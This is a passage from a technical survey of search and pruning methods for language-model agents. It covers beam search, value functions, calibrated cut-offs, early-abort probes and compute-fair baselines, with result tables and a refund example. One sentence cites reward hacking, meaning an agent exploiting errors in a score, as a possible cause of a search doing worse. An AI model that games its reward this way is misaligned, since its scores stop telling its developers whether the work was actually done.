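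Yu, Li and Wang (2025) observed a decline of this kind in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. They compared beam search with independent sampling, using 7-billion-parameter models and the same number of finished solutions for both methods, and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. On GSM8K, a search guided by a process reward model led by more than 20 percentage points with one solution, but was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On the harder MATH problems, a search guided by a value model fell behind at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. Sampling more candidates for a beam of fixed width did not help, and sometimes lowered coverage.

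The gap was largest where the value model had the least information. For one of the models, it was 3 points on the easiest MATH problems, 24 on the hardest, and 33 on the hardest when training had excluded them. The researchers traced between 77% and 89% of the failures to steps where the search dropped a workable partial solution. Coverage overstates the benefit of independent sampling, because a deployed agent must return one answer and may not recognise the correct one. The results still show that a wide beam can discard solutions that unguided runs would have found.

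### AgentPRM by beam width

The same pattern appears in agent tasks when the value function is poor. Xi and colleagues tested beam search with beams of two, four and eight trajectories, and the same number of candidates per trajectory. They compared AgentPRM, which was trained on temporal-difference targets, with a value model trained on copied outcomes and an outcome reward model trained on complete trajectories. In TextCraft, the third task in the table, the agent makes items by following recipes from the game Minecraft. The figures are success rates in percent, except on BabyAI, where they are average rewards multiplied by 100.

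| Task and scorer | 0.5B agent: 2×2 | 4×4 | 8×8 | 3B agent: 2×2 | 4×4 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, outcome model | 19.5 | 18.5 | 8.0 | 51.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| WebShop, copied outcomes | 30.0 | 50.0 | 57.5 | 50.5 | 59.0 | 54.5 |
| WebShop, AgentPRM | 30.5 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 61.0 | 72.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI, outcome model | 73.8 | 74.9 | 78.8 | 83.9 | 83.5 | 83.7 |
| BabyAI, copied outcomes | 84.6 | 86.5 | 88.1 | 72.7 | 84.9 | 89.1 |
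| BabyAI, AgentPRM | 82.9 | 87.7 | 90.4 | 84.4 | 89.6 | 89.8 |
| TextCraft, outcome model | 25.7 | 24.7 | 27.8 | 38.1 | 41.2 | 43.3 |
| TextCraft, copied outcomes | 25.7 | 26.8 | 26.8 | 39.1 | 40.2 | 44.3 |
| TextCraft, AgentPRM | 28.8 | 29.9 | 32.9 | 47.4 | 51.5 | 56.7 |

On WebShop, the smaller agent's score fell from 19.5 to 8.0 as the search guided by the outcome model widened. An agent of the same size, fine-tuned on expert runs, scored 30.5 without search, so searching with this scorer was worse than not searching at every width. One possible cause is that the outcome model learned from complete trajectories, but the search used it to score partial ones. Xi and colleagues saw a similar decline in their best-of-N tests and suggest that false positives or reward hacking (exploiting errors in a score) caused it.

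AgentPRM improved with every increase in width, but some gains were very small, such as the 0.2 points on BabyAI with the larger agent between the last two settings. The tests used 100 tasks for WebShop, 90 for BabyAI and 97 for TextCraft, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about five points. The drop from 59.0 to 54.5 for copied outcomes may therefore be chance, but the outcome model's drop from 19.5 to 8.0 is more than twice its standard error. Because beam width and candidates per step changed together, the table cannot show which caused the gains or losses.

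### Number of candidates and sampling temperature

Zainullina and colleagues tested one-step lookahead on their 50 software problems, varying only the number of candidates. The success rate rose at first and levelled off at eight candidates. They interpret this plateau as the limit of what their value function can distinguish.

The effect of adding candidates also depended on the sampling temperature. With few candidates, a higher temperature gave better results, because a low one tends to produce near-copies of the same action. With many candidates, the temperature mattered little as long as it was not too low. Their main experiments used four candidates at a temperature of 0.9. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (Li and Tao, 2026) found that a lack of diversity can also limit beam search in tool-use agents.

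In the software experiments, lookahead also raised the average score of runs that went on to fail, as expected when a search selects actions whose value is overestimated. A developer can monitor this effect with little extra work by repeating the calibration check on guided runs. If the gap between scores and outcomes widens, that is a reason to reduce the search width.

The limit of eight candidates is specific to that value function and agent. The small research agents guided by Seer, for example, improved a great deal with 32 candidates, while the largest one did no better with 32 than with four.

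### Reducing the damage from scoring errors

Zainullina and colleagues suggest retraining the value function on guided runs to correct inflated scores. They expect this would also make more than eight candidates useful. Their reasoning is sound, but they did not test this prediction.

An ensemble averages the scores of several value functions. If four functions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the overestimate with eight equally good candidates falls from 0.14 to 0.07. Functions trained on the same data share many errors, and averaging does not remove those. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) averages several scorers in searches on mathematical problems and reports better accuracy and efficiency, but its method also addresses redundant states in the search, so the gains may not come from averaging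 alone.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, tested a cheaper ensemble that adds only a few parameters to one model. The score of a partial solution is

v = x · b + x · (W + W₀) · ζ

Here x is the model's internal representation of the text, b gives the average estimate, W₀ is a fixed random matrix, and ζ is a vector of ten random numbers. Training adjusts W to cancel W₀ wherever there is enough data, so the score hardly changes with ζ for familiar text but varies widely for unfamiliar text. To fill each place in the beam, the search draws a new ζ and takes the candidate with the highest score, a method called Thompson sampling.

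The table shows coverage on GSM8K in percent.

| Finished solutions | Independent sampling | Ordinary value-guided search | Search with the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9 | 75.4 | 67.8 |
| 8 | 84.7 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| 16 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 90.5 |

The ensemble removed most of the decline in wide searches. With 256 candidates, it scored 5.5 points above the ordinary search. But it did worse with a single solution, and at 16 solutions it only matched independent sampling. The researchers add that it helps little on MATH, where the value model is poor. Adding a bonus for uncertainty to the average score did worse than ignoring uncertainty, probably because the bonus favours the actions with the largest errors. For a refund or another irreversible call, subtracting a penalty for uncertainty would be more cautious, but the researchers did not test this.

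Randomness can help even without an ensemble. In their study of scaling flaws, Yu and colleagues picked candidates with probabilities that rise with the score, instead of always keeping the top eight. This kept at least one workable solution more often, by about 2 percentage points on GSM8K, 3 to 6 on MATH, and up to 12 on difficulty levels missing from the training data. They measured single selection steps, not complete searches. The method suits a wide beam better than a search that executes only one call, because a wide beam can give a few places to lower-ranked trajectories.

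Capping the width is the simplest remedy and has the most direct support, from the plateau at eight candidates and the declines on WebShop and in mathematics. The developer can choose the cap using data from the ranking test. If 16 candidates from each history have been sampled and measured, the developer can draw random subsets of 2, 4 and 8 and compute the selection gain for each size without further tool calls. The cap is the smallest size whose gain is close to the highest. This method sets only the number of candidates per step. Choosing the beam width still requires a few full searches on held-out tasks, starting with a width of one and increasing it until the success rate no longer clearly rises.

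## Deciding which trajectories to drop

A beam search with a width of four that generates four candidates from each trajectory drops twelve of every sixteen candidates, and it usually cannot return to any of them. Dropping poor branches saves computation, but the agent can fail the task if the search drops the only good one.

### Dead ends

A dead end is a history from which the current policy almost never succeeds, for example one where V is below 0.05. A stronger policy might still succeed from there. An agent that has searched for order 4417 by customer name six times and keeps repeating the search will probably run out of steps, but a better model or a person could finish the task. If the agent has instead refunded the full amount, and the shop cannot take money back, no policy can complete the task correctly.

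A search can drop the branch in both cases, because the same policy would continue it. When no branches are left, handing the task to a stronger model makes sense after the repeated searches, but it cannot undo the wrong refund.

Outcome labels do not show which kind of dead end a run reached. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, trained small models to recognise coding runs that were heading for failure, using the final outcome to label earlier steps. They note that such a label does not prove that the run could not have recovered with a different continuation. A single failure doesn't even prove that the history was a dead end for the current policy. If n continuations from a history all fail, the 95% upper limit on its value is

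1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 17% after 16 failures, and it takes 59 failures to bring it below 5%.

### Keeping the best few or stopping below a threshold

A relative rule compares branches with each other, as beam search does when it keeps the best two. An absolute rule compares each branch's score with a fixed threshold. A rule that drops branches scoring too far below the best one is also relative, but the number of branches it keeps can vary. The table applies all three rules to four branches.

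| Scores | Keep the best two | Drop below 0.30 | Drop if more than 0.15 behind the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.85 | Keeps two | Keeps all four | Keeps all four |
| 0.80, 0.60, 0.50, 0.10 | Keeps 0.80 and 0.60 | Keeps all but 0.10 | Keeps only 0.80 |
| 0.08, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 | Keeps two | Keeps none | Keeps all four |

When every branch is good, keeping only the best two discards branches that are almost as good as the survivors. This does little harm if the scores are right, but it removes useful backups if they are wrong. A score threshold would keep them all, so the compute needed can grow exponentially. With three candidates per step, one history becomes 243 after five steps.

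When every branch is bad, a search with a fixed beam width of two keeps running two attempts that are very unlikely to succeed. A threshold ends the search instead, which is sensible if the harness can hand the case to a person. But on a hard task that the policy solves 8% of the time, a threshold of 0.30 may end every attempt at the start, including those that would have succeeded. Unlike ranking, a threshold also requires calibrated scores.

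The two rules work well together because the beam width limits computation when many branches look good, and a low threshold ends the search when none do.

### How mistakes add up

If a search has one good branch and a 5% chance of dropping it at each step, the branch survives 20 steps with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Raising that probability to 90% requires the chance of dropping the branch to be no more than about 0.5% per step.

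This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs. Together they pass 98% if they reject the same runs, but only 96% if they reject different ones. By the same reasoning, twenty checks that each reject 5% of successful runs could leave anywhere from 95% of them to none. A value function that underrates an unusual approach will probably do so at every step, so the share of successful runs that survive is often higher than 36%. Still, developers can infer little about the error rate per run from the error rate per step, so they should measure the per-run rate directly.

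Error rates can also be far above 5%. In *PAC-CF*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to score possible next cities on 24 route-planning problems, each with 50 cities and a known shortest route. At decisions where the correct next city was not the nearest one, keeping the top four candidates dropped the correct city 64% of the time, and keeping the top six dropped it 39% of the time. These decisions eliminated the shortest route in all 24 problems with four candidates, and in 23 with six.

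Averaging 16 scores for each city narrowed the gap between the correct city and the top-scored one, but the correct city's average rank stayed at 5.11. Averaging reduces random noise but not systematic errors. The test is strict because another route may be almost as short, and the scorer was not trained for the task.

### Decoys that fill the beam

A wider beam does not always protect the good branch. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that for any fixed beam width, there is a task on which beam search drops the only good action at the first step. The construction is short:

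1. Let the beam width be b. The first history offers b + 1 decoy actions and one good action.
2. Each decoy has a step score of 1, and the good action has a step score of 0.
3. Every action leads to a history with only one possible next action. That next action earns a reward after the good action and nothing after a decoy.
4. The search ranks partial trajectories by the sum of their step scores. The decoys fill all b places, so the search drops the good action before any reward appears.

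A wider beam solves this task, but the same construction with b decoys would defeat a beam of width b.

The proof does not assume that the step score predicts future reward. Log-likelihood, for example, need not predict it. If issuing the refund, writing to the customer and searching again are all more likely under the model than reading the refund policy, an ordinary beam search of width three drops the only call that reveals the fee.

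Beam search succeeds on this construction with an exact value function because the function estimates the final reward. Q is positive for the good action and zero for every decoy, so even a beam of width one keeps the good action. A learned value function also works if its errors are small enough. When every estimate is within 0.1 of the true value, an action whose true value is more than 0.2 above the decoys' always ranks first. With larger errors, decoys can still fill the beam, particularly if the value function overestimates many similar calls.

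Wang and colleagues also prove that looking ahead can solve such a task without a value function, because simulating each action and the one after it reveals the reward. They show that this fails when rewards come later than the simulation reaches. When the only reward comes at the end, a short simulation needs a value function to score the history at the point where it stops.

### PAC-CF's cut-off for search

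Qian and colleagues set the cut-off from tasks on which they know which branches led to a solution. PAC-CF drops a candidate only if its score is too far behind the best candidate from the same history. To find out how far is too far, a developer runs the existing search on calibration tasks without PAC-CF and records every set of scored candidates. A verifier then identifies the valid candidates, meaning those that led to a correct solution. For each set with a valid candidate, the developer computes

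gap = highest score of any candidate − highest score of a valid candidate

The gap between the top score and the highest score of a valid candidate is zero if a valid candidate ranks first. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to make 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8. Three possible first steps score 82, 80 and 76, and only the lowest-scored one can reach 24. Keeping only the two highest-scored steps loses the solution, while keeping every step within a cut-off of at least 6 points from the top score preserves it.

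Each calibration task contributes its largest gap anywhere in the search. With n tasks and a target of 95%, the cut-off is the k-th smallest of these gaps, where

k = 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up

For 99 tasks, k is 95. If the new task is like the calibration tasks, its largest gap is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 gaps, so it falls within the cut-off at least 95% of the time. Because the calibration uses only the largest gap from each task, the 95% applies to the whole search and does not shrink with every step. The method needs at least 19 calibration tasks to reach 95%.

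The guarantee holds only if new tasks come from the same source as the calibration tasks and the search reaches at least one set of candidates that includes a valid one. It covers only the path the original search would have taken. Once PAC-CF drops branches, the search may use its budget elsewhere and encounter different choices. A developer who changes the scorer, the search method or the type of task has to calibrate again. Applying a fixed beam width to the surviving candidates would also void the guarantee, because this could drop the valid candidate that the cut-off had kept.

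Qian and colleagues tested five search methods, none of them a fixed-width beam search, on arithmetic puzzles, block stacking and tool use. With budgets of 100 to 500 model requests per task, PAC-CF gave modest reductions of 6% to 9% in requests and 7% to 10% in tokens. The average task score rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points, but the improvement was clear only at the two smallest budgets. Scores on the arithmetic puzzles fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points.

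The paper also gives a theoretical reason for caution. If the scorer's systematic error can be as large as L, the analysis guarantees that a candidate is safe to drop only if its true value is more than 4L below the best, or more than 0.20 below when L is 0.05. Smaller differences may be enough to rank candidates but not to discard one permanently.

### Early-abort probes

Ruan and colleagues apply an absolute rule to single runs. They predict failure from the agent's hidden states, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. A probe, here a logistic regression, uses the hidden state at the end of the agent's action to estimate the chance that the run will fail. Each of the first six rounds has its own probe and threshold, and the harness stops the run if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

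The developer chooses the share of successful runs that must survive all six checks, such as 90%. To divide the permitted losses among the rounds, the method tests 46,656 combinations of strictness on validation tasks and chooses the one that saves the most computation while keeping survival two percentage points above the target. It can make the check strict in rounds where the probe is reliable and switch it off in the others.

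The table shows the share of generated tokens saved, in percent, compared with the best policy that checks in only one round.

| Environment and agent | One check, 90% target | Six checks, 90% target | One check, 95% target | Six checks, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1 | 60.2 | 25.8 | 45.0 |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0 | 34.7 | 10.7 | 17.2 |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9 | 47.3 | 14.3 | 26.8 |
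| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2 | 35.9 | 8.0 | 20.6 |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8 | 24.7 | 1.1 | 13.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3 | 54.9 | 3.8 | 41.5 |

These savings reduce the number of tasks solved. If the target is for 90% of successful runs to survive, an agent that normally solves half its tasks would solve about 45%. Average survival stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the target in every setting, but a formal guarantee requires testing the fixed thresholds on fresh runs. If none of n successful runs is lost in that test, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the survival rate is at least 0.05^(1/n). Claiming 95% survival requires 59 successful runs, 98% requires 149 and 99% requires 299. If any successful run is lost, more are needed. The claim holds only for tasks like those tested.

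The probes need access to the model's internals, which commercial APIs generally do not provide. With only visible signals, such as token probabilities and error messages, the savings for Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop at the 95% target fell from 41.6% to 9.9%. All the agents were small, and the savings figures do not subtract the overhead of extracting hidden states.

On TextCraft, the probes could separate failures from successes fairly well after just one round, when the agent had done very little. They may partly be detecting hard tasks, which would not help a search choose between branches of the same task.

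### When stopping early pays

*StopLoss* gives a simple test of whether the savings justify the lost successes. Let g be the share of computation saved, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the original computation, and r the share of successes lost. The cost per solved task changes by the factor

(1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

Stopping early lowers this cost only if g is greater than m + r. Monitoring adds almost no cost when the search already scores every step with a value function, but using a separate language model as the monitor can be expensive. When Claude Opus 5 monitored a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, stopping early saved 16% of the agent's costs, but monitoring added 45%.

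Liang and colleagues instead used an ensemble of small models that read the last three steps. They set the stopping threshold to lose at most 5% of successes on calibration tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent lost 1.0% of its successes, and the cost per solved task fell by 4.5%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the cost fell by 24.2%, but the agent lost 27.8% of its successes. The researchers suggest that longer runs contributed to this loss, since each additional check is another chance to stop a run that would have succeeded.

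Under the formula, more computation can make up for losing a solved task. This may be true when an agent generates training data, but not when it abandons a customer's refund.

### Forecasts from the agent itself

An agent can also predict its own failure. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs and asked the agent at each turn how much of its budget it still needed, allowing "impossible" as an answer. The table shows what would have happened if the harness had stopped each run the first time the agent answered "impossible".

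| Agent | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of turns in successful runs at which the agent answered "impossible". A long run has more turns at which it could be stopped, so its chance of being stopped can be higher than the rate in the table. Overall, success rates fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings figures do not account for the tokens needed to produce the forecasts.

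The forecasts were usually too optimistic. On runs that failed, the agents still considered success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. "Impossible" also meant impossible within the budget, so an agent with more tokens might have succeeded from some of these histories. An agent's own forecast is therefore a reasonable extra signal, but a weak basis for dropping branches early.

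### Comparing a run with earlier runs

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, predict the outcome of a run by comparing it with earlier runs of the same task. Their model, Precog-RM, converts each action and tool response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then combines these into one point for the whole run. The average point of a few successful runs serves as a reference for success, and that of a few failed runs as a reference for failure. If a new run lies at distances s and f from the two references, its estimated chance of success is

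exp(−s) / [ exp(−s) + exp(−f) ]

A version for unfinished runs stops a run only when its confidence in either success or failure reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it stopped 45% of runs on τ²-bench, correctly predicted the outcome of 84% of those, and saved 20% of all steps. On BFCL, it stopped 37% of runs, correctly predicted the outcome of 90% of those, and saved 16% of all steps. On simulated medical cases, its predictions were close to chance at every threshold.

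The reference runs must come from the same task, so the method suits training, where an agent attempts each task many times. Gill and colleagues used it to stop runs early during reinforcement learning on customer-service tasks. One setting reduced training computation by 47.3%, and the trained agent solved 31.9% of the test tasks, compared with 35.0% without early stopping. When an agent handles a new customer's order, it has no earlier runs to compare with, so a general value function is more practical.

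### Keeping dropped branches in reserve

A search can keep a dropped branch in reserve and return to it if the surviving branches do badly. Suppose a beam search of width one reads the refund policy (Q = 0.80) and keeps the repeated search by name in reserve (Q = 0.60). If the policy page returns an error and that branch's value falls to 0.35, the reserved branch has the higher score and the beam search can switch to it. Koh and colleagues' web search works this way throughout.

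Keeping branches in reserve takes memory and requires an environment that can be restored, and the reserved branches go out of date once the agent writes to a live account. The reserve should include branches from several steps back, because going back one step rarely rescued a failed run in the pilot analysis by Li and colleagues.

A search can also drop a run but keep its useful work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) stopped software runs that a small model predicted would fail, then restarted the agent with the code edits from the stopped run. This raised the share of issues solved from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting without the edits gave 66.8%, so nearly all the gain came from keeping them.

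### Reserving places for different branches

A beam can fill up with small variations on one approach. In a beam of width four, a developer could allow at most two branches from the same parent, or reserve one place for the best branch that begins with a different kind of call from the others. Either rule helps protect against a value function that overrates a whole family of actions, but it can also drop a branch that scored higher than one it keeps.

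In the decoy construction, ranking by score alone always drops the good action. Reserving one of the b places for a randomly chosen candidate gives it a one-in-three chance of surviving, because the b − 1 highest-scoring decoys fill the other places and leave two decoys and the good action as candidates for the last one. Adding more decoys would reduce this chance.

### Resampling in proportion to value

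Agentic Monte Carlo replaces the fixed cut-off with a weighted lottery. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, run N trajectories in parallel and occasionally draw N new ones from them, with replacement. Promising trajectories tend to gain copies, and poor ones tend to disappear. When rewards come only at the end, the chance of drawing a trajectory is proportional to

exp[ (current value − value at the last resampling) / β ]

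where β controls how strongly the draw favours high values. The weight uses the change in value because the previous draw already took the earlier value into account.

Suppose four trajectories started from the same history and now have values of 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.10. With β = 0.2, each draw picks them with probabilities of 62%, 23%, 14% and 2%. Over four draws, there is a 2% chance that the highest-valued trajectory is never picked and a 7% chance that the lowest-valued one is picked at least once. Beam search with a width of two would always keep only the first two. Resampling can therefore keep a trajectory whose value was underestimated, but it sometimes drops the best one.

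The researchers compared their method with best-of-N, using 15 trajectories for each. They trained the value function on the final rewards of ordinary runs and resampled only at selected steps, which limits the chances of losing a good trajectory. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Environment | Agent | One run | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
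| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| ScienceWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| ScienceWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Both methods picked the final trajectory by its true reward, so the scores are higher than a deployed agent could expect without a reliable check. The comparison still isolates the effect of resampling fairly well. Resampling helped in five of the six cases and clearly hurt in the sixth. Hwang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1's TextCraft runs were too short and too similar to train a good value function, so some promising trajectories were dropped. Dropping trajectories early has little benefit when most complete runs already succeed.

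### Setting a threshold on held-out runs

A developer can set an absolute threshold with the same reasoning as PAC-CF:

1. Choose the largest acceptable share of lost successes, such as 5%.
2. Run the agent on held-out tasks with its final search settings but no threshold. The tasks should resemble those in deployment, including in length.
3. For each solved task, record the lowest score at any step of the trajectory that the search returned.
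4. Sort these n lowest scores. Set the threshold to the k-th smallest, where k is 0.05 × (n + 1), rounded down, and drop only trajectories that score below it.
5. Count the steps that the threshold would have saved and the successes it would have lost.
6. Test the fixed threshold on new tasks, and repeat the procedure whenever the policy, the value function or the mix of tasks changes.

Suppose an agent solves 99 of 150 held-out refund requests, and the harness scores each call by its Q before executing it. Each solved request has a lowest-scoring call, and the five smallest of these scores are 0.12, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27 and 0.31. With n = 99, k is 5, so the threshold is the fifth smallest score, 0.31.

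On order 4417, this threshold lets the agent retry opening the refund policy after an error, because that call has a Q of 0.45. It rules out a full refund once the agent has read about the fee, because that call has a Q of 0.30. If no call reaches 0.31, the harness passes the order to a person.

The threshold would have stopped four of the 99 successful runs. Suppose it also stops 20 of the 51 failed runs and saves 116 of the 1,500 steps in total. Then the share of steps saved, g, is 7.7% and the share of successful runs lost, r, is 4.0%, so the number of steps per solved request falls by about 4%. But four customers who would have received the right refund now have to wait for a person. If the shop finds that too many, it can lower the acceptable loss to 1%, which sets the threshold at 0.12. The search would still avoid the full refund, because the refund minus the fee scores 0.95 and ranks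 higher.

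## Results in tool-calling agents against simpler uses of compute

A search with four candidates per step uses several times the computation of a single run. It is worth building only if it solves more tasks than a simpler use of the same computation, such as running the agent several times and voting on the answer, or switching to a larger model. Most published experiments compare a search with a single run, so it is still partly unclear whether search does better than these alternatives.

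### Rules for a fair comparison

A fair comparison gives each method equal resources, but no single baseline matches a search in both tokens and tool calls. One-step lookahead with four candidates samples as many actions as four complete runs but executes only as many tool calls as one. A developer should therefore compare it with both a single run and four runs. The token count should include input and output tokens for the policy, the scorer and any model that merges answers. Counting only output tokens understates the compute used by a language-model scorer, which processes the whole history again at every step.

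The compared methods should also use the same policy, with the same weights, prompt, harness and sampling temperature. If the scorer is itself a capable language model, another baseline should test that model on the task directly, without the weaker agent.

The final answer has to be chosen by a rule that would work in deployment. Many papers count a task as solved if any of N runs succeeds. With a 40% chance of success per run and independent attempts, at least one of five runs succeeds 92% of the time, but a developer who picks one of the five at random gets a successful run only 40% of the time. The success rate with a vote or a learned scorer usually falls between those figures.

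Finally, the test needs enough tasks. When two methods attempt the same n tasks, only the tasks on which they disagree carry information. If the first method alone solves b tasks and the second alone solves c, then

difference = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

where the approximation holds for small differences. If the methods disagree on 20% of tasks, the standard error is 6.3 percentage points with 50 tasks and 2.5 points with 320. Most agent benchmarks have between 50 and 250 tasks, so a lead of three or four points is weak evidence.

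### Guided search and merged runs in KARL

Each question in BrowseComp-Plus asks for one person, work or event that satisfies several conditions. The clues are spread across a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. The only tool the agent in *KARL* has is document search. Its calls only read data, so any number of runs can happen in parallel. The researchers first trained the agent on this kind of question by reinforcement learning.

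The value-guided search samples two candidates per step, completes 17 runs, and picks the answer by weighted vote. On 230 test questions, it raised accuracy to 70.4%, from 59.6% for a single unguided run.

The weighted vote adds up the value scores of all runs that gave the same answer. Suppose one run answers X with a score of 0.9, two runs answer Y with 0.6 and 0.5, and three runs answer Z with 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Best-of-N returns X, which has the highest single score. A majority vote returns Z, and the weighted vote returns Y, which has the highest total, 1.1. On BrowseComp-Plus, the weighted vote did better than the majority vote, so the value scores were informative about finished runs. Best-of-N did worse than voting, probably because it relies on a single score that may be too high.

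The 10.8-point gain reflects the combined effect of lookahead at each step, 17 runs instead of one, and the weighted vote. Isolating the effect of lookahead would have required a comparison with unguided runs of the same policy, combined by the same weighted vote. Seventeen such runs would match the guided search in tool calls, and 34 would roughly match it in sampled actions.

The closest published comparison is with what *KARL* calls parallel thinking. The agent completes N ordinary runs, and then the same model receives the N final answers, can search again, and writes one answer. The policy was a sister model trained on two tasks, and it scored 58.5% on BrowseComp-Plus in a single run. The table gives its scores on six kinds of question.

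| Task | One run | 10 runs merged | 20 runs merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, finding one item | 58.5 | 67.5 | 69.5 |
| TREC-Biogen, medical reports | 80.2 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| FreshStack, software problems | 55.2 | 58.6 | 58.1 |
| FinanceBench, figures in company accounts | 76.0 | 84.5 | 84.2 |
| QAMPARI, complete lists | 47.8 | 59.7 | 60.8 |
| PMBench, internal company notes | 35.7 | 47.8 | 49.0 |

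Merging 20 runs gained 11.0 points on BrowseComp-Plus, about the same as the value-guided search. The two scores, 70.4% and 69.5%, differ by two questions out of 230, and each has a standard error of about three points. The guided search generated more text but ran fewer document searches. It sampled roughly 34 runs' worth of actions and executed 17 runs' worth of searches, while the merged runs used 20 of each, plus a short final run.

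Merging also works on tasks where voting does not, such as writing medical reports, because voting needs matching answers and two reports are never identical. The merging model can also combine partial answers. On PMBench, with five runs to merge, it wrote a better answer than any of the five 23.7% of the time, which a method that only selects among runs cannot do. The researchers describe the benefit of value-guided search as more dependent on the task, but they give scores for it only on BrowseComp-Plus. For agents that write reports or long lists, there is more evidence for merging than for guided search.

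### When every candidate gives up

Li and Tao found that beam search with a width of three did worse than a single run. Two of their three task sets, WikiSQL and WikiTQ, ask questions about database tables, which the agent answers by writing queries. The third uses Freebase, a large store of facts joined by named relations. All the tools only read data, so the harness could branch freely. For the database questions, Claude Haiku 3.5 proposed actions and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 was prompted to score them. For the Freebase questions, Sonnet both proposed and scored the actions.

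The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. A greedy run always writes the most likely next token.

| Method | WikiSQL, 51 questions | WikiTQ, 49 questions | Freebase, 69 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy run | 39.2 | 28.6 | 13.0 |
| Beam search | 27.5 | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| Beam search, candidates shown earlier ones | 39.2 | 30.6 | 27.5 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 49.0 | 38.8 | 23.2 |
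| Any success in five runs | 49.0 | 40.8 | 31.9 |

On the database questions, problems began when a query returned an error. In one case, the agent asked for a list of tables using a command from a different database system. With greedy decoding, the agent then tried another command. At the beam search's sampling temperature of 0.7, all three candidates were apologies saying that the agent could not find the information. On WikiSQL, this happened in 25 histories, and no history had both an apology and a retry among its candidates. For 28 of the 51 questions, the search selected an apology as its final answer.

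A better value function would not have helped in those 25 histories, because it can only rank the actions that the policy proposes. In the refund example, if all three candidates after an error page tell the customer that the shop cannot help, even a perfect value function would pick one of them. A few more samples would probably not have helped much either, since none of the 75 candidates in those histories was a retry.

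Li and Tao's remedy is to sample the candidates one at a time, showing the model the calls and responses of the earlier ones. This brought beam search on WikiSQL back to the greedy score. On Freebase, it raised beam search from 7.2% to 27.5%, gaining 17 questions and losing 3, which would be very unlikely by chance. It adds no model calls, but the candidates can no longer run in parallel, because the harness has to execute each one before sampling the next. If a candidate is a refund or another write, the harness can only do this in a copy of the environment. A simpler safeguard, which they did not test, would be to include the greedy action among the candidates. On WikiSQL, this would at least have given the scorer some retries to choose from.

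The size of the failure is less certain than its cause. Beam search answered six fewer questions correctly than the greedy run on WikiSQL and one fewer on WikiTQ. The greedy run used a temperature of zero, and there is no result for a single run at 0.7, so sampling may explain part of the loss. The Freebase set consists of 60 questions that the greedy run failed and nine that it answered correctly. This selection favours every method other than the greedy run, because a fresh attempt will solve some of the 60 by luck. Beam search still answered only five of the 69 correctly, compared with nine for the greedy run.

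The scorer was a prompted model, so the experiment does not test a trained value function. The best-of-N row counts a question as solved if any of five runs got it right, so a deployed agent could not reach that figure without a way to recognise the right answer. The five runs were cheaper, however, at about $2 for all of WikiSQL, compared with $7 for the beam search and $31 for the Monte Carlo tree search.

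Using Sonnet 4.6 alone did better than all of these. Sonnet, the model that scored Haiku's candidates, answered 76.5% of the WikiSQL questions in a single greedy run. Li and Tao's best result with Haiku was 60.8%, from a tree search that also wrote notes on its failed attempts. They gave the database questions to Haiku because Sonnet left too little room to measure an improvement. It therefore makes sense to try Sonnet as the agent before paying for it to score every step.

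### Learning from pairs of calls

Li and colleagues, whose pilot analysis found that the model's preferred tool was often the worse one, built a value function to make that choice. An ordinary log shows what followed the call that the agent made and nothing about the calls it passed over. They therefore train on pairs of alternative calls from the same or similar histories, each with an estimated chance of success. The pairs come from three places:

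1. Logged runs that reached similar points and then used different tools. The value of each tool is the share of those runs that succeeded.
2. A simulator built from the order in which logged runs used the tools. It draws a success probability for each tool and a reliability for each transition between tools, and multiplies them along a path.
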